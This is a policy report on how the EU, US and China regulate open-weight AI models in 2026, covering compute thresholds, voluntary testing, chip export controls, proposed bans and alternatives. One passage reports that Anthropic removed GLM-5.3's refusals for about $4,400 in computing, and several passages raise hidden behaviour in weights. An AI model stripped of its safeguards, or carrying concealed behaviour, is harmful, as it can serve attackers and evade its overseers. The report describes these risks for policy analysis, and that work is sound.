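Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If they can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ calculations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. For an ordinary model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

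The lawyer who fine-tunes gpt-oss-20b on her letters uses far less computing than these limits, and so does someone who removes a model's safeguards. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to strip GLM-5.3 of its refusals. At $2 an hour for a GPU that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, this would buy about 8 × 10²¹ calculations, a quarter of the lowest limit in the guidelines. The computing test therefore spares ordinary users paperwork, but it also exempts the cheap modification that worries safety researchers most.

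Other parts of the Act apply to what people do with a model. For example, a company that builds a tool for screening job applicants will have duties for that high-risk system once those rules take effect, regardless of who published the weights. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as deployers.

### American testing and legislation

Federal testing of AI models in the United States is voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that in May 2026 these three companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the testing centre CAISI access to unreleased models. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, but it lacked permanent legal standing.

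In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary programme to review companies' most advanced models. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but hadn't published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Outsiders know about its scope mainly from leaks. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, officials told American companies on August 4 that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt.

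This exemption has a limited effect, because a voluntary American programme couldn't have forced Moonshot AI or Z.AI to hand over unreleased models. CAISI can still test their models once the weights are public, as it did with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but by then a bad result can only serve as a warning. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended a flexible approach in general, saying that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours.

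States could set stricter rules. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes a Massachusetts bill, endorsed by Anthropic, that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. Repeated testing is more useful for a hosted model than for one with published weights, because the provider can fix or withdraw a hosted model after a bad result.

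#### Support for American models, warnings about Chinese ones

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to identify what keeps people from adopting American open models and to help remove those barriers, according to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026). The department would also publish assessments of leading models from foreign adversaries, covering data security, censorship and potential help with weapons, and compare their cost and performance with those of American models. The bill would impose no ban. It passed a House subcommittee on September 1, 2026, and PolicySoup's bill tracker, *H.R. 10152 (119th)*, lists it at the committee stage.

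The November report by the two House committees goes further. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, its main recommendations are to prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and bar the use of federal cybersecurity grants to pay for them. A Department of Homeland Security order already excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the committees also want a national initiative to develop American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Congress and the administration don't have to follow the committees' recommendations.

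The administration has also discussed making companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Officials had not yet restricted or punished Chinese AI companies, according to a November Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American hosts. This keeps customer data away from Alibaba but doesn't rule out hidden behaviour in the weights.

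### Export controls on chips and rented computing

American export law generally doesn't cover published technology and software, so downloading public weights doesn't count as an export that needs a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it didn't apply to published weights. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

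*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points. It begins with the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required a licence before any foreign person could use them. Anthropic could comply by switching the models off, but Moonshot AI couldn't switch off the published copies of K3.

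Export controls therefore concentrate on chips. In January 2026, the Commerce Department set conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number sent to American customers, and require buyers to screen their own customers so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely.

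On May 31, the department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) clarified that companies headquartered in China, or with a parent company there, need a licence even when they buy chips for use in another country. Its guidance allows legitimate data centres to keep using the chips they already have until further notice.

Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that a US rule issued on November 16, with immediate effect, requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users. Exporters also need additional licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US administration sees a high risk of diversion. According to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю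 до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*, American suppliers also need permission to sell to data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips provide.

That limit is about 40 times the minimum of eight GPUs K3 needs, although the chip types may differ. A group that rents one server to misuse K3 would stay far below the limit. The rule is much better suited to slowing the training of new models than to controlling the use of published ones.

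Chip controls have not stopped Chinese companies from training strong models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. The controls may even encourage companies to publish their weights. Webster points out that a company with few chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. Publishing the weights lets other companies supply the hardware.

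### Openness and control in China

China's leader, Xi Jinping, said in July 2026 that countries must encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The same speech called for security and controllability and for measures against loss of control, so Webster disagrees with observers who took Xi's statement as an unconditional endorsement of open weights. He concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

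Existing Chinese rules mostly apply to services. According to Sokhansanj, they require security assessments and registration for services that could influence public opinion, screening for forbidden content, and labels on synthetic material. The rules make little distinction between open and closed models. Like European and American rules, they have limited reach over a model that runs offline.

Webster doubts that this gap worries Beijing much. A dissident could run a model privately, but reaching many people in China means using platforms that verify users' identities and monitor what they post. The models also have some political restrictions in their weights. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for a future crackdown.

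The Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. It allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3, so Webster infers that it found their risks acceptable. He wrote this on August 17. Eight days later, Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which was far better at exploiting software flaws, and the government allowed that release too.

China's government also has commercial and diplomatic reasons to allow releases. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and talent, and challenge the high prices of American providers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the strategy to Huawei's expansion in telecommunications: Chinese companies give the weights away and sell the products and services around them, which makes customers dependent.

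China may still restrict exports of open-weight models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover them. In late November, the House Homeland Security Committee still said only that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access. If China adopted such restrictions, foreign users might lose access to later models.

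### What a ban would require

Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. To ban Chinese open-weight models, the United States would first have to define them. A definition that covers only models published by Chinese companies would miss Composer 2, the programming model Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but one that includes every descendant would cover a very large number of models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face alone.

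The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Inspectors could find radios on towers, but the models would be difficult to trace because people can rename them, alter them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

The government would also need a suitable legal power, and the Commerce Department's Entity List may not provide one. The list mainly restricts what companies may export to a listed firm and doesn't by itself forbid them to use what that firm has published. SiliconANGLE reports that the department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the list, and that this would in effect have required American companies to get a licence to use their models. But Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, and Hugging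 Face still ran the company's GLM-5.2 during the July attack, which suggests that listing doesn't impose such a requirement.

Rules on foreign technology suppliers would be a closer fit. In 2024, the Commerce Department used them to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software and updates in the United States, but existing customers could legally keep using their copies. Sanctions are another possibility, but the emergency-powers law behind them exempts informational materials. Courts blocked an attempt to ban TikTok in 2020 partly because of that exemption, and supporters of open weights might invoke it too.

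#### Whom a ban would bind

A ban would bind American companies with products to sell and reputations to protect, and could also bind American download sites and cloud hosts. It would not bind foreign developers or users outside the United States, and authorities would struggle to enforce it against someone who already has a copy at home.

In a July post published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that banning American businesses from using these models would have little safety benefit because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

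A commentary in Tech Policy Press supports outlawing dangerous open-weight models that have failed safety assessments. It points out that governments outlaw many things, including guns, even though some criminals will ignore the law. It also argues that people who want to misuse these models need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company to run them, and that a ban could cover both.

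That reply is more convincing about cloud companies than about downloads. A ban could make it harder to rent a server from an American company to run K3, though criminals could use stolen accounts or foreign hosts. It would have little effect on small models, which people can copy in minutes and run at home. A ban based on failed safety tests would be better targeted than one based on nationality, but it would require tests that account for later modifications, and few developers run such tests.

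Legitimate users would bear much of the harm from a ban on Chinese models. The House report itself finds that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones at the price and performance the market demands. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Brookings expects a ban to invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate, and compares the ban to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the American market.

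A ban limited to federal agencies and contractors would avoid most of these problems. The government already inspects its own systems and can put conditions in its contracts. Such a ban could protect public services from hidden behaviour in Chinese models, but it would not stop criminals from using them.

### Alternatives to a ban

The industry letter of July 24, 2026, opposes a ban on open weights. An August copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 names, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The letter concedes that open weights have "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It asks the government to give startups and researchers more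 computing power, invest in shared data and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout. In his reply, Amodei accepts much of the letter, including its claims about access and customer control, and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether they publish the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one they keep secret. He also fears that people will misuse powerful models or that the models themselves will behave dangerously, and he thinks open weights may increase this risk.

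He proposes three measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer may depend on the field. In cybersecurity, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate an attack within hours. In biology, Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute.

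Mandatory testing can lead to bans on individual models, which the phrase "no ban" can obscure. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the government to have legal power to block dangerous deployments. If a model fails its test and the government forbids its release, the developer loses the right to publish it, though this is narrower than banning open weights as a category. Amodei also admits that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, since it would be in China's interest too.

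Critics see commercial motives behind these positions. Axios expected Amodei's proposals to revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls the company's position on open weights defensible in principle, but notes that the company has ample capital. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says leaders of closed laboratories have amplified the concern by calling open competitors inherently risky. The letter's signatories also have commercial interests. Together AI and Fireworks AI sell hosting for open-weight models, and DoorDash told the House committees that it uses several Chinese model families.

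#### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

Leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation by Chinese companies. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes requiring any laboratory that claims this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations.

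The institute wants to give developers an alternative to Chinese models. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American models made up 36.5%. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models had permissive licences, compared with 29% of the American ones. American releases are also irregular, so developers can't plan around them.

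The trade would bind only laboratories that want the protection, and it wouldn't limit what Chinese companies publish. It works only if the laboratories can publish models that are strong enough to compete with the Chinese ones, safe enough to release, and no threat to the developers' intellectual property. The institute believes such models exist but admits that the range is narrow. If the evaluation is too strict, the published models could be too weak to win users from Qwen. If it is too lenient, laboratories could release unsafe weights to meet a fixed schedule, and nobody could take them back.
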